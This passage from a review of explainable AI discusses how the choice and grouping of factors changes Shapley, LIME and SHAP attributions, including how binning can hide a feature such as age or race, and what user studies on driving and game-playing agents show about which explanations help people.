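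Going from two factors to three also changes responsibility. Both factors had a responsibility of 1, and the wet road still does, but each sensor has 1/2 because its witness must include the other sensor, as with the collision risk and the exit in the lane-change example. Mean RESP falls from 1/2 for "vehicle" to 1/16 for each sensor.

The first set of factors is useful to a passenger who wants to know whether the car would have braked if no vehicle had been there, in which case both sensor reports would have been different. An engineer who wants to know what would have happened if one sensor had missed the vehicle needs the second set. A low score for radar is right for the engineer's question, since lidar would have made up for the loss, but it would mislead a passenger who took it to mean that the vehicle hardly mattered.

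Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power*, a guide to scores of this kind, that changing the groups changes the game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. Other formulas have the same problem. The Banzhaf value, for example, averages a factor's contribution over all sets of the other factors, weighting each set equally. It gives "vehicle" and "wet" 1/2 each. When the analyst splits "vehicle" into radar and lidar, they get 1/4 each, which still adds up to 1/2, but the wet road's score rises to 3/4.

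### Grouping in advance

An analyst who has listed radar and lidar separately can combine them in two ways. Adding their Shapley values afterwards gives 1/3, while treating them as one unit from the start gives 1/2. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, recommend the second method. For a group G_i, they define

$$\phi_{G_i} = \sum_{T} \frac{|T|!\,(G-|T|-1)!}{G!}\,\big(v(T \cup G_i) - v(T)\big)$$

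Here G is the number of groups, T runs over every set of the other groups, and v(T) is the model's expected output given the values of all features in T. This is the standard Shapley formula with groups in place of single features, so the members of a group always enter together.

Jullum and colleagues prove that both methods give the same result under two conditions. The model must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups must be statistically independent. The car fails the first condition because a vehicle makes it brake only on a wet road. If R, L and W stand for radar, lidar and wet, with 1 for true and 0 for false, its rule is

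$$\text{brake} = (R + L - RL)\,W = RW + LW - RLW$$

With a baseline of zeros, Shapley values divide each product equally among its factors. Radar gets 1/2 from RW and loses 1/3 to the last term, which leaves 1/6. If radar and lidar are merged into one unit, the last term has only two parts and subtracts 1/2 from each, so "vehicle" gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1/2. The methods differ only because of the three-factor term, which exists because the sensors duplicate each other.

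Jullum and colleagues also compared the methods in simulations with ten features in three or five groups. In linear models, products of two features from different groups did not make the methods' results differ, but strong correlations between the groups did. In a nonlinear model with pairs of features from different groups, the results differed considerably even when the features were independent. This is puzzling because both methods should divide a term with two independent features in the same way. The difference may come from an error in the simulation's estimates.

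Grouping features in advance keeps duplicate sensors from inflating the wet road's score. It also saves computation, because with 50 features in five groups, the formula has 16 terms instead of about 560 trillion.

A group's score doesn't show which member of the group mattered. Jullum and colleagues scored groups of features in a model that predicts car insurance claims. They put 13 features, including income, marital status, gender and distance to work, into a group called "personal information". For a single mother of four, this group raised the predicted risk the most. They found this unsurprising because she drives 27 miles to work and two of her children drive. But the group's score doesn't support that explanation over any other, because it could be the same if the increase came from her gender. They acknowledge that groups can disguise the contributions of single features.

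The effects of a group's members can also cancel out, so the group scores 0 even though several members affect the output. Naudot and colleagues point out that a high score can mean that the members have a strong effect together or that several of them are important individually.

The Owen value, which Naudot and colleagues also describe, keeps more detail. It divides the credit between the groups, which the analyst still has to choose, and then divides each group's share among its members. In the braking example, the wet road gets 1/2 and each sensor gets 1/4.

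### Correlated factors

Correlated factors create a further problem, because under the formula for v(T), knowing one factor can have the same effect as knowing another. Suppose a different car brakes whenever its radar reports a vehicle and never uses its lidar. The two sensors always agree, and a vehicle is ahead half the time. Learning that either sensor reports a vehicle raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, so each sensor has a Shapley value of 1/4, even though the lidar has no effect on braking.

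Another common definition of v changes each factor without regard to its correlations with the others. Under this definition, radar gets 1/2 and lidar gets 0. If the analyst groups the sensors, the group gets 1/2 under both definitions. Grouping removes the disagreement, but it also hides that the car doesn't use its lidar, which an engineer would want to know.

*Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) likewise recommends scoring sets of features directly, because dividing importance among near-duplicates can obscure how important they are. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreements between explanation methods to correlated and interacting features, and mainly addresses them by dividing the situations into regions instead of dividing the factors. On wet roads, for example, braking depends only on the vehicle, so the vehicle gets all the credit. This works best when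 effects change abruptly, since gradual changes may take many regions to describe.

### Words and patches of an image

Text and images have no ready-made list of factors, so the analyst has to divide them into units. The standard example is LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues that hides words or image patches (superpixels). It describes the input with a list of ones and zeros, which they call an interpretable representation, where 1 means a word or patch is present and 0 means it is absent.

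The simple model that LIME fits gives each part a weight. If z′ is a random list of ones and zeros, z the corresponding text or image and f the original model, LIME looks for a small number of weights w that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

where π_x(z) is larger if z is closer to the original input. The weights are the explanation. They depend on how the analyst divided the input and on what replaces an absent part, neither of which belongs to the model.

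Sokol and Flach examine both choices in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (2020) and its later journal version, *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* (2024). Text is the easier case, because many text models accept a sentence with a word missing. But splitting a sentence into single words scores "not" and "good" separately, so Sokol and Flach suggest grouping words to capture such dependencies.

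An image model needs a value for every pixel, so removed patches must be filled with something. Ribeiro and colleagues describe covering them in grey, while Sokol and Flach describe LIME as filling each patch with its own average colour. Sokol and Flach show how much the fill can matter, using a photograph that a network classifies as an Eskimo dog with a probability of 83%. When they filled all patches but one with their average colours, the probability was still 77%. When they filled the same patches with black, it was 9%. Using average colours leaves a drop of only 6 percentage points to attribute to the patches, so most of them will look unimportant.

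To measure this more generally, Sokol and Flach took 100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and divided each into 5 to 40 patches. They covered random selections of patches using eight different fillings and recorded how much the probability of the network's original answer changed. Filling each patch with its average colour removed the least information, and the gap between this and the other fillings grew with the number of patches. A small patch tends to have nearly the same colour throughout, so replacing it with its average hardly changes it. The six fixed colours, from black to pink, all had similar effects, as did filling each patch with a random colour.

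Sokol and Flach conclude that analysts should avoid average colours. The results support this if the aim is to hide a patch from the network. They don't show that black is a neutral substitute, because part of the larger change it produces may be the network's response to an unrealistic image. Averaging the results over 100 images could also hide cases where the choice of fixed colour matters.

### Bins in a table

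Analysts often sort numerical factors, such as the time to collision, into bins. Suppose a car brakes if the time to collision is under 4 seconds. It is now 3 seconds, and the bins are "under 2", "2 to 4" and "over 4". LIME represents each factor with only two values, giving a sample a 1 if it falls into the same bin as the current value and a 0 otherwise. The 0 therefore covers both "under 2", where the car brakes, and "over 4", where it doesn't.

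If a linear model with an intercept has only one factor, whether a sample is in the current bin, that factor's weight is the average braking in the current bin minus the average braking in the other bins. For the same car and bins, the weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 if half the other samples come from "under 2", and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 if nine-tenths do.

Sokol and Flach derive a similar result for two factors and a linear model without an intercept. Let m₁ be the average output when the first factor is present and m₂ the average when the second is. Let p be the share of samples with the first factor that also have the second, and q the share of samples with the second that also have the first. Solving their equations gives the weights

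$$\theta_1 = \frac{m_1 - p\,m_2}{1 - pq}, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{m_2 - q\,m_1}{1 - pq}$$

For the car that brakes for a vehicle on a wet road, equal numbers of samples of each kind give "vehicle" and "wet" a weight of 1/3 each. If the analyst instead draws nine times as many samples with a vehicle on a dry road, both p and m₁ fall from 1/2 to 1/10, the weight of "vehicle" falls to 0.05, and the weight of "wet" rises to 0.47. An analyst can therefore change which factor seems more important without changing the factors. LIME's weighting by closeness has the same effect as changing the number of samples.

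In a model with an intercept, samples with neither factor present can change the other weights as well as the intercept, because those weights measure differences from it. Sokol and Flach say that these samples affect only the intercept, which isn't correct for such a model.

Sokol and Flach recommend using a decision tree to choose the bins, because a tree puts the boundaries where the model's output changes. In tests on four datasets, trees produced bins with more uniform outcomes than quartiles (four bins with equal numbers of samples) did, and needed far fewer combinations of bins. On housing prices, for example, a tree with 80 combinations outperformed quartiles with 441. The comparison is biased towards trees, since they choose boundaries to maximise this uniformity and Sokol and Flach measured it on the data they had used to fit the trees. They also used the datasets' true outcomes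 instead of a model's predictions, so the tests don't measure how well the bins match a particular model.

The number of values also affects Mean RESP, which depends on the share of a factor's possible values that would change the action. In the braking example, "vehicle" has a score of 1/2. If the analyst replaces it with a factor that has the values "none", "car", "truck", "bus" and "motorcycle", only "none" stops the braking, and the score falls to 1/5. Splitting the values that would change the action raises the score instead. If "dry" is split into dry asphalt, dry concrete and dry gravel, the score for "wet" rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

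### Making an unwelcome cause look small

These choices let a developer play down a cause. A carmaker that wants to blame the weather rather than its car's following distance could list nine sensors as separate factors instead of one vehicle. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from lending. It uses SHAP, widely used software that estimates the Shapley values of a model's inputs. A lender's model rejects an applicant aged 30, and SHAP shows her age as important because 30 is unusually low among the lender's applicants. If the lender instead describes her as "under 50", as most applicants are, her age seems to matter much less.

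In data from a US census survey, changing the age bins moved one person's age from the most important feature to the fifth. Hwang and colleagues had divided age into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. They then used an optimiser to search for bin boundaries that would make age look unimportant while keeping fidelity at least as high as with equal ranges. Fidelity is the share of people for whom the scores still add up to the original prediction. On the task of predicting income, fidelity was 89% with two bins and 95% with seven, so with two bins the explanation contradicted the decision for about one person in nine.

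Merging categories worked even better. When the task was to predict who has public health insurance, putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero, with 98% fidelity. An explanation can't show that a model treats two groups differently if its factors put them in the same category.

Hwang and colleagues say they kept the model fixed in these attacks and changed only the inputs to the explainer. In their formal description, however, the lender trains the model on the altered data. In separate experiments, they retrained the model for each set of bins, and age moved by as much as 20 places in the ranking. Part of that movement may reflect real differences between the models.

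Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, froze a model that predicts income, checked that it stayed the same, and used SHAP and LIME to explain its predictions for 120 people under six ways of binning age. Both methods draw random samples, so their scores vary between runs. Patel measured this noise by rerunning each method on the original data. The typical change in SHAP's score for age was between 2.4 and 59 times the noise. The typical change in LIME's score exceeded the noise in only two of the six cases, partly because LIME is noisier.

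Checking the predictions would not have revealed these changes in the explanations. Binning changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people, but depending on the bins, between 45% and 94% kept the same predicted class while SHAP's score for age changed by a large amount. The ranking of features was much more stable, and the three most important features typically stayed the same under every set of bins.

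The stability of the top three features in Patel's study seems to contradict the large changes in rank that Hwang and colleagues found. But Hwang and colleagues emphasise extreme cases and retrained their models, whereas Patel reports medians for a frozen model. Age also isn't necessarily among the top three features, and with the coarsest bins its rank changed for 80% of people under SHAP. Patel studied only one dataset, one model and one feature, so the top three may not be as stable in other cases.

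Patel also proves that, for the version of SHAP in the study, binning a frozen model's input is the same as explaining the original model for a different person. One set of bins changes the age of everyone between 44 and 90 to 67, so a 45-year-old applicant would receive an explanation of how the model treats a 67-year-old, compared with other people whose ages have also changed.

### Checking an explanation against other groupings

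Jullum and colleagues say there is no gold standard for grouping features and suggest computing several explanations of the same prediction. Since the scores aren't comparable across groupings, an analyst should compare the conclusions instead. In the braking example, both sets of factors support the conclusion that the car braked because of a vehicle and a wet road. Only the three-factor set suggests that the wet road mattered more, so that claim depends on the grouping. For methods that use random samples, Patel recommends also rerunning the same grouping to see how much the scores vary by chance.

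Readers can judge an explanation better if its author reports the factors, the bins, the baseline, the value that stands for "absent" and how the samples were drawn. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover these data-preparation decisions. In their scenario, the auditor receives only data that the lender has already prepared, so the auditor can't separate categories that have been merged. An auditor who can run the model on the original categories can change one applicant's race from White to Black and see whether the prediction changes. This test isn't possible when White and Black are merged into one category.

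A factor should be split when the inputs it groups affect the car's decisions differently. To test the factor "vehicle", an engineer can remove the radar report and the lidar report separately in many scenes. If the car always responds the same way to either loss, a single factor is enough for a passenger. If losing the radar stops the car from braking in fog but losing the lidar doesn't, the explanation should name the sensors separately, at least for foggy scenes.

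Splitting only the group with the highest score saves time, but it can miss important parts of other groups. *CafGa* (2025), which presents a tool that lets users choose their own groups of words, describes an earlier method that splits text this way, starting with whole paragraphs. If one sentence in a paragraph counts strongly in favour of the model's answer and another counts strongly against it, the paragraph may score close to zero, so the method would never split it. Testing the members of a few low-scoring groups as well would reveal some of these cases.

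## What abstract factors do for the people who read explanations

To test whether explanations based on abstract factors help people, researchers ask which explanations they prefer, ask how well they understand the agent or how much they trust it, or give them a task, such as predicting the agent's next action. These tests can give different results, because people may like an explanation without learning anything from it.

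### Which reasons people prefer

In the first of two driving studies by Nashed and colleagues, 189 people from the United States and Canada watched three short clips of a simulated car. After each clip, they read seven explanations of the car's behavior and ranked them by how well each would help someone understand it. Four explanations came from the researchers' causal methods and cited current state factors, future states, rewards or transition probabilities. The other three came from earlier heuristic methods. The method by Elizalde and colleagues cites state factors, the one by Khan and colleagues cites rewards, and the one by Wang and colleagues cites transition probabilities.

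People's preferences, from most to least preferred, were:

1. causal explanations citing current state factors or future states
2. heuristic explanations citing state factors
3. causal explanations citing rewards or transition probabilities
4. heuristic explanations citing rewards
5. heuristic explanations citing transition probabilities

The study found no significant difference between the two kinds of explanation that share first place, or between the two that share third. The other differences had p-values below 0.0001. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one. The statistical test is designed for separate groups of people, but the same people ranked all seven explanations, so the exact p-values are unreliable. Differences this clear would probably remain significant under a more suitable test.

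When causal and heuristic explanations cited the same kind of reason, people preferred the causal ones. But they preferred heuristic explanations that cited state factors to causal explanations that cited rewards or transition probabilities, so in that comparison the kind of reason mattered more than whether the method was causal.

To explain why the car moved to the right lane, a heuristic method gave only one reason, that "the car was in the left lane". The causal method added that "the estimated time to collision in the left lane was 2 seconds" and that the right lane was empty. The causal explanation is better, but it is also longer, and Nashed and colleagues don't report controlling for length. People may therefore have preferred causal methods partly because they gave more reasons.

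The researchers also compared the kinds of reason regardless of method, and current state factors ranked above future states. They used the highest rank each person gave to any explanation of each kind. This favored state factors, which had two explanations on the list, over future states, which had only one. If people had ranked the explanations at random, the better of the two would have beaten the single one two times out of three. State factors also ranked above rewards and transition probabilities, and those comparisons don't have this bias because each of those kinds also had two explanations.

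Nobody in this study read an explanation based on pixels or other raw inputs. The results therefore show that people prefer state factors to other reasons that can be put into words, but not how much they gain from factors compared with raw inputs.

### Passengers and drivers

In their second study, Nashed and colleagues told one group that they were passengers who could not influence the car, and another that they were drivers who could press a key to signal that they wanted to take over. The 199 participants each watched eight clips, with one causal explanation per clip. They rated on a five-point scale how the explanation affected their trust and understanding, and whether it was necessary.

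The two groups gave different ratings to explanations that cited future states (p = 0.0053). The researchers ran four tests, one for each kind of reason, so they required a p-value below 0.0125 for significance. The differences for current state factors and rewards were not significant, though rewards came closer (p = 0.06).

The result for future states is weaker than it looks. The test compares whole distributions of ratings, so it doesn't show which group found the explanations more helpful. The ratings also combine three questions and several clips, so each person contributed about six ratings for each kind of reason. If the test treated these as independent, the true p-value is higher than reported. The test detected no difference for current state factors, but this doesn't prove that passengers and drivers need the same factors, since both groups rated the same explanations.

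The researchers also asked the drivers whether they would take control after reading each explanation. In every scenario, explanations citing current state factors led to the lowest share of takeover requests, and those citing rewards generally led to the highest. The answers are closer to behaviour than trust ratings are, but the choice was still hypothetical. Fewer takeovers are an improvement only if the car is driving well. If it has misjudged the gap to another vehicle, a good explanation should make the driver more likely to take over.

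In both studies, the results were consistent across age, gender, use of technology and frequency of driving. Nashed and colleagues think this should give practitioners confidence that the findings will hold in many settings. But the participants were all English speakers recruited online in two countries, and none rode in a real car.

### Predicting what an agent will do

Madumal and colleagues tested how well people understood an agent playing StarCraft II by asking them to predict its actions. They divided 120 participants evenly into four groups, who watched five 15-second clips of the agent. Three of the groups could ask why the agent had taken an action, or why it hadn't taken another, and read the answer next to a diagram. All participants then watched eight more clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a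 wrong prediction earned 0.

| Explanations | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chains, abstract version | 10.90 |
| Causal chains, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Relevant factors without a causal chain | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Abstract causal chains helped participants predict actions better than no explanations (p = 0.006) or relevant factors alone (p = 0.034) did. Scores hardly changed when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", so participants rarely chose that answer. On average, participants who read abstract causal chains predicted about 5.5 of the eight actions correctly, compared with 4.2 for those who read no explanations.

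The third group's explanations also named state factors, for example by stating that an action was likely to increase a certain factor, but they didn't connect that factor to the agent's goal. This group did barely better than the group without explanations (p = 0.93). With only 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but it provides no evidence that naming factors is enough by itself.

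Participants rated abstract causal chains higher than relevant factors alone for completeness, satisfaction and sufficient detail. The group that saw these chains also predicted the agent's actions better than the other groups did, but did not rate their own understanding of the agent significantly higher. Studies that measure only self-rated understanding can therefore miss a real improvement.

### Reasons and traffic rules

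In *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza (2022) tested what explanations passengers need from an automated car. In an online experiment, 101 people in the United Kingdom imagined being passengers in 24 driving scenarios, each presented as a series of drawings with a written explanation. Some scenarios showed ordinary driving, and others showed near misses, collisions or encounters with emergency vehicles.

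Omeiza gave each of four groups a different kind of explanation, then tested all the groups with 30 multiple-choice questions. Ten asked who had broken the traffic rules, ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which statement fitted a scene.

| Kind of explanation | What it covers | People | Average correct answers out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why not | Why the car didn't act differently | 24 | 20.2 |
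| Why | Why the car acted as it did | 27 | 17.8 |
| What | What the car is doing | 26 | 16.1 |
| What if | What would follow from an action | 24 | 15.5 |

Guessing would give 7.5 correct answers on average. The "why not" group did significantly better than the "what" and "what if" groups. This fits the view that people who ask for an explanation have an alternative in mind and want to know why it didn't happen.

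But the explanations also differed in content. In one near miss, the "what" explanation was "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle". The "why not" explanation added that a vehicle had unexpectedly come out of a side road, and that vehicles on side roads have to yield. Most "why" explanations also referred to a traffic rule or sign, but the "why not" explanations often stated the rule outright.

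The "why not" group may have scored higher partly because it had read the traffic rules more often. Omeiza made the cars drive on the right and invented new road signs so that participants' previous driving experience would matter less. Participants had to learn the new rules from the scenarios, and a third of the questions were about who had broken them. To separate the effect of reading the rules from the effect of the explanation type, a researcher could add the same rule to all four kinds of explanation.

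### How much detail to include

Few experiments vary how abstract an explanation is while keeping the method the same. Madumal and colleagues did this by comparing two versions of their causal chains. The detailed version added the agent's smallest individual actions to the graph. People who read the abstract version scored 0.7 points higher, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.735). The results are compatible with any difference from 2.6 points in favor of the abstract version to 1.1 points in favor of the detailed version.

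*Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) compared abstract and specific spoken explanations produced by the same explainer. An abstract explanation might mention an obstruction where a specific one mentions a cyclist. Thirty-nine people heard both kinds in a physical driving simulator. The two kinds had similar positive effects on how safe and how anxious passengers felt, but only the specific explanations influenced how much they wanted to take over the driving.

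Omeiza also describes a simulator experiment with 39 people that varied how accurately the car perceived its surroundings. Accuracy matters here because specific explanations can expose errors that abstract ones hide. If a car brakes because it mistakes a plastic bag for a pedestrian, "there was an obstacle ahead" sounds reasonable to a passenger who can see the bag, but "there was a pedestrian ahead" reveals the mistake and gives the passenger good reason to consider taking over. *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), which examines specificity together with perception errors, accordingly treats abstract explanations as less transparent than specific ones.

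Abstract explanations can also be too vague to affect trust. Gyevnar and colleagues cite a driving study in which explanations that mentioned only high-level manoeuvres, such as turns and lane changes, had little effect on drivers' trust. They conclude that people need finer detail, such as the relative position or acceleration of other vehicles.

No studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to vary the level of abstraction while keeping the method fixed, so the evidence doesn't show which level helps people most. The existing experiments compare only two levels, and the best one may lie between or beyond them.

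### How many factors, and for whom

The number of factors matters as well as their level of detail. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in studies with people that explanations become much less useful if they draw on more than about 32 concepts. Existing methods used hundreds or even thousands. The explanations were for models that classify images, so the limit may be different for agents. The StarCraft agent's nine factors are well below it, unlike the hundreds of variables in the game's interface.

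The right factors also depend on the reader's job. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue that different users need different kinds of features, especially experts who make decisions with a model's help. They base this on their experience building such systems, not on a controlled experiment. They also recommend converting features from the form a model takes as input into one people can use. For instance, a car's network might receive speed as 1.3 standard deviations above average, but a driver needs it in kilometres per hour.

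A short explanation written for a passenger would not give accident investigators enough detail. In Omeiza's example, an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses the road, and nobody sees it happen. The investigators need a comprehensive and faithful record of what the car observed and which rules and signs it acted on, most of which would be useless to a passenger.

The passenger's explanation could still be a summary of the investigators' record. "The car braked for a pedestrian" would link to the detector's output, which would link to the camera images. Both readers would get an account of the same decision, and a passenger who doubted the summary could ask for more detail.

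### What ratings of trust measure

Many of these studies also asked people how much they trusted the agent. Madumal and colleagues found that their explanations had no significant effect on whether people felt confident in the agent or considered it predictable, reliable or safe. They suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent is untrustworthy, a good explanation shouldn't have raised trust in it.

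Gyevnar and colleagues did find an increase in trust when they tested CEMA, their system for explaining an automated car's decisions by simulating alternatives. First, 54 people watched animations of four driving situations and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. In a second survey, 200 people rated CEMA's explanations and the best human-written ones on a five-point scale. Half answered questions about trust before seeing any explanations, and the other half answered them afterwards.

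The second half reported slightly more trust in automated cars (0.11 points), but trust remained low. People who rated CEMA's explanations higher also reported more trust. This doesn't show that the explanations increased trust, because people who already trusted automated cars may have rated the explanations higher.

Gyevnar and colleagues think trust may have stayed low because people want cars to drive more cautiously. In one situation, the car enters a junction without stopping to give way. CEMA's explanation is that stopping would have made the car take longer to reach its goal. A passenger may understand this explanation and trust the car less because of it.

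In the second driving study by Nashed and colleagues, ratings of trust and understanding correlated at 0.68. Explanations that improve understanding may well increase trust, but some people may also simply give high ratings to everything. The researchers acknowledge that self-reported trust has known weaknesses and that participants may not all mean the same thing by "trust". Psychologists also think that trust develops over time, so ratings after a few short clips may be a poor predictor of how someone will treat a car after a month.

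Nashed and colleagues suggest studying reliance, meaning whether people depend on the agent, because researchers can sometimes observe it directly. People need to rely on the agent in the right cases. Suppose passengers let a car continue 80% of the time, both when it is making a mistake and when it isn't. The table shows how two explanations might affect these rates.

| | Car is right: passengers let it continue | Car is wrong: passengers let it continue |
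|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 80% |
| Explanation A | 90% | 90% |
| Explanation B | 90% | 40% |

If the car is usually right, both explanations lead passengers to rely on it more often and might raise their ratings of trust. But passengers step in for 20% of the car's mistakes with no explanation, 10% with explanation A, and 60% with explanation B.

None of the studies described here measured reliance in this way. Omeiza mentions related work in which displaying the car's uncertainty reduced people's workload and improved how well they took over control. Researchers could use the same kind of performance test to compare explanations that use different factors.

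### Explanations that people like but that misreport the agent

As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, people's ratings can't show whether an explanation is faithful. The CEMA study suggests that faithfulness may have little effect on the ratings. CEMA computed causes with the car's own planner, while the people who wrote explanations had only watched animations and had to guess the car's reasons. Yet when the survey marked which explanations came from CEMA, people didn't rate those significantly higher than the human-written ones. When the survey didn't mark them, people rated CEMA's explanations only about 0.2 points higher on the five-point scale.

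Some of the guesses may have been right, but a wrong guess can sound just as convincing, particularly when it describes how a sensible person would have acted. For example, the Pong agent followed its opponent's paddle, so the faithful explanation for its moving up is that the opponent's paddle was higher. That sounds like a mistake, and most readers would probably prefer the explanation that the ball was higher, since people play by following the ball.

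Prediction tasks are a better check than ratings because researchers score the answers against what the agent actually does. For instance, the causal chains of Madumal and colleagues may include steps the agent will never take. But people predicted the agent's actions better after reading them, which is evidence that the chains contained some accurate information about the agent.

A prediction task can detect a false explanation only if it includes cases where the false and faithful explanations lead to different predictions. In ordinary games of Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so people told that the agent relies on the ball would predict its moves about as well as people told, correctly, that it relies on the opponent's paddle. If the researchers hid that paddle, the first group would expect the agent to keep playing well, while the second would have reason to expect it to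 fail.
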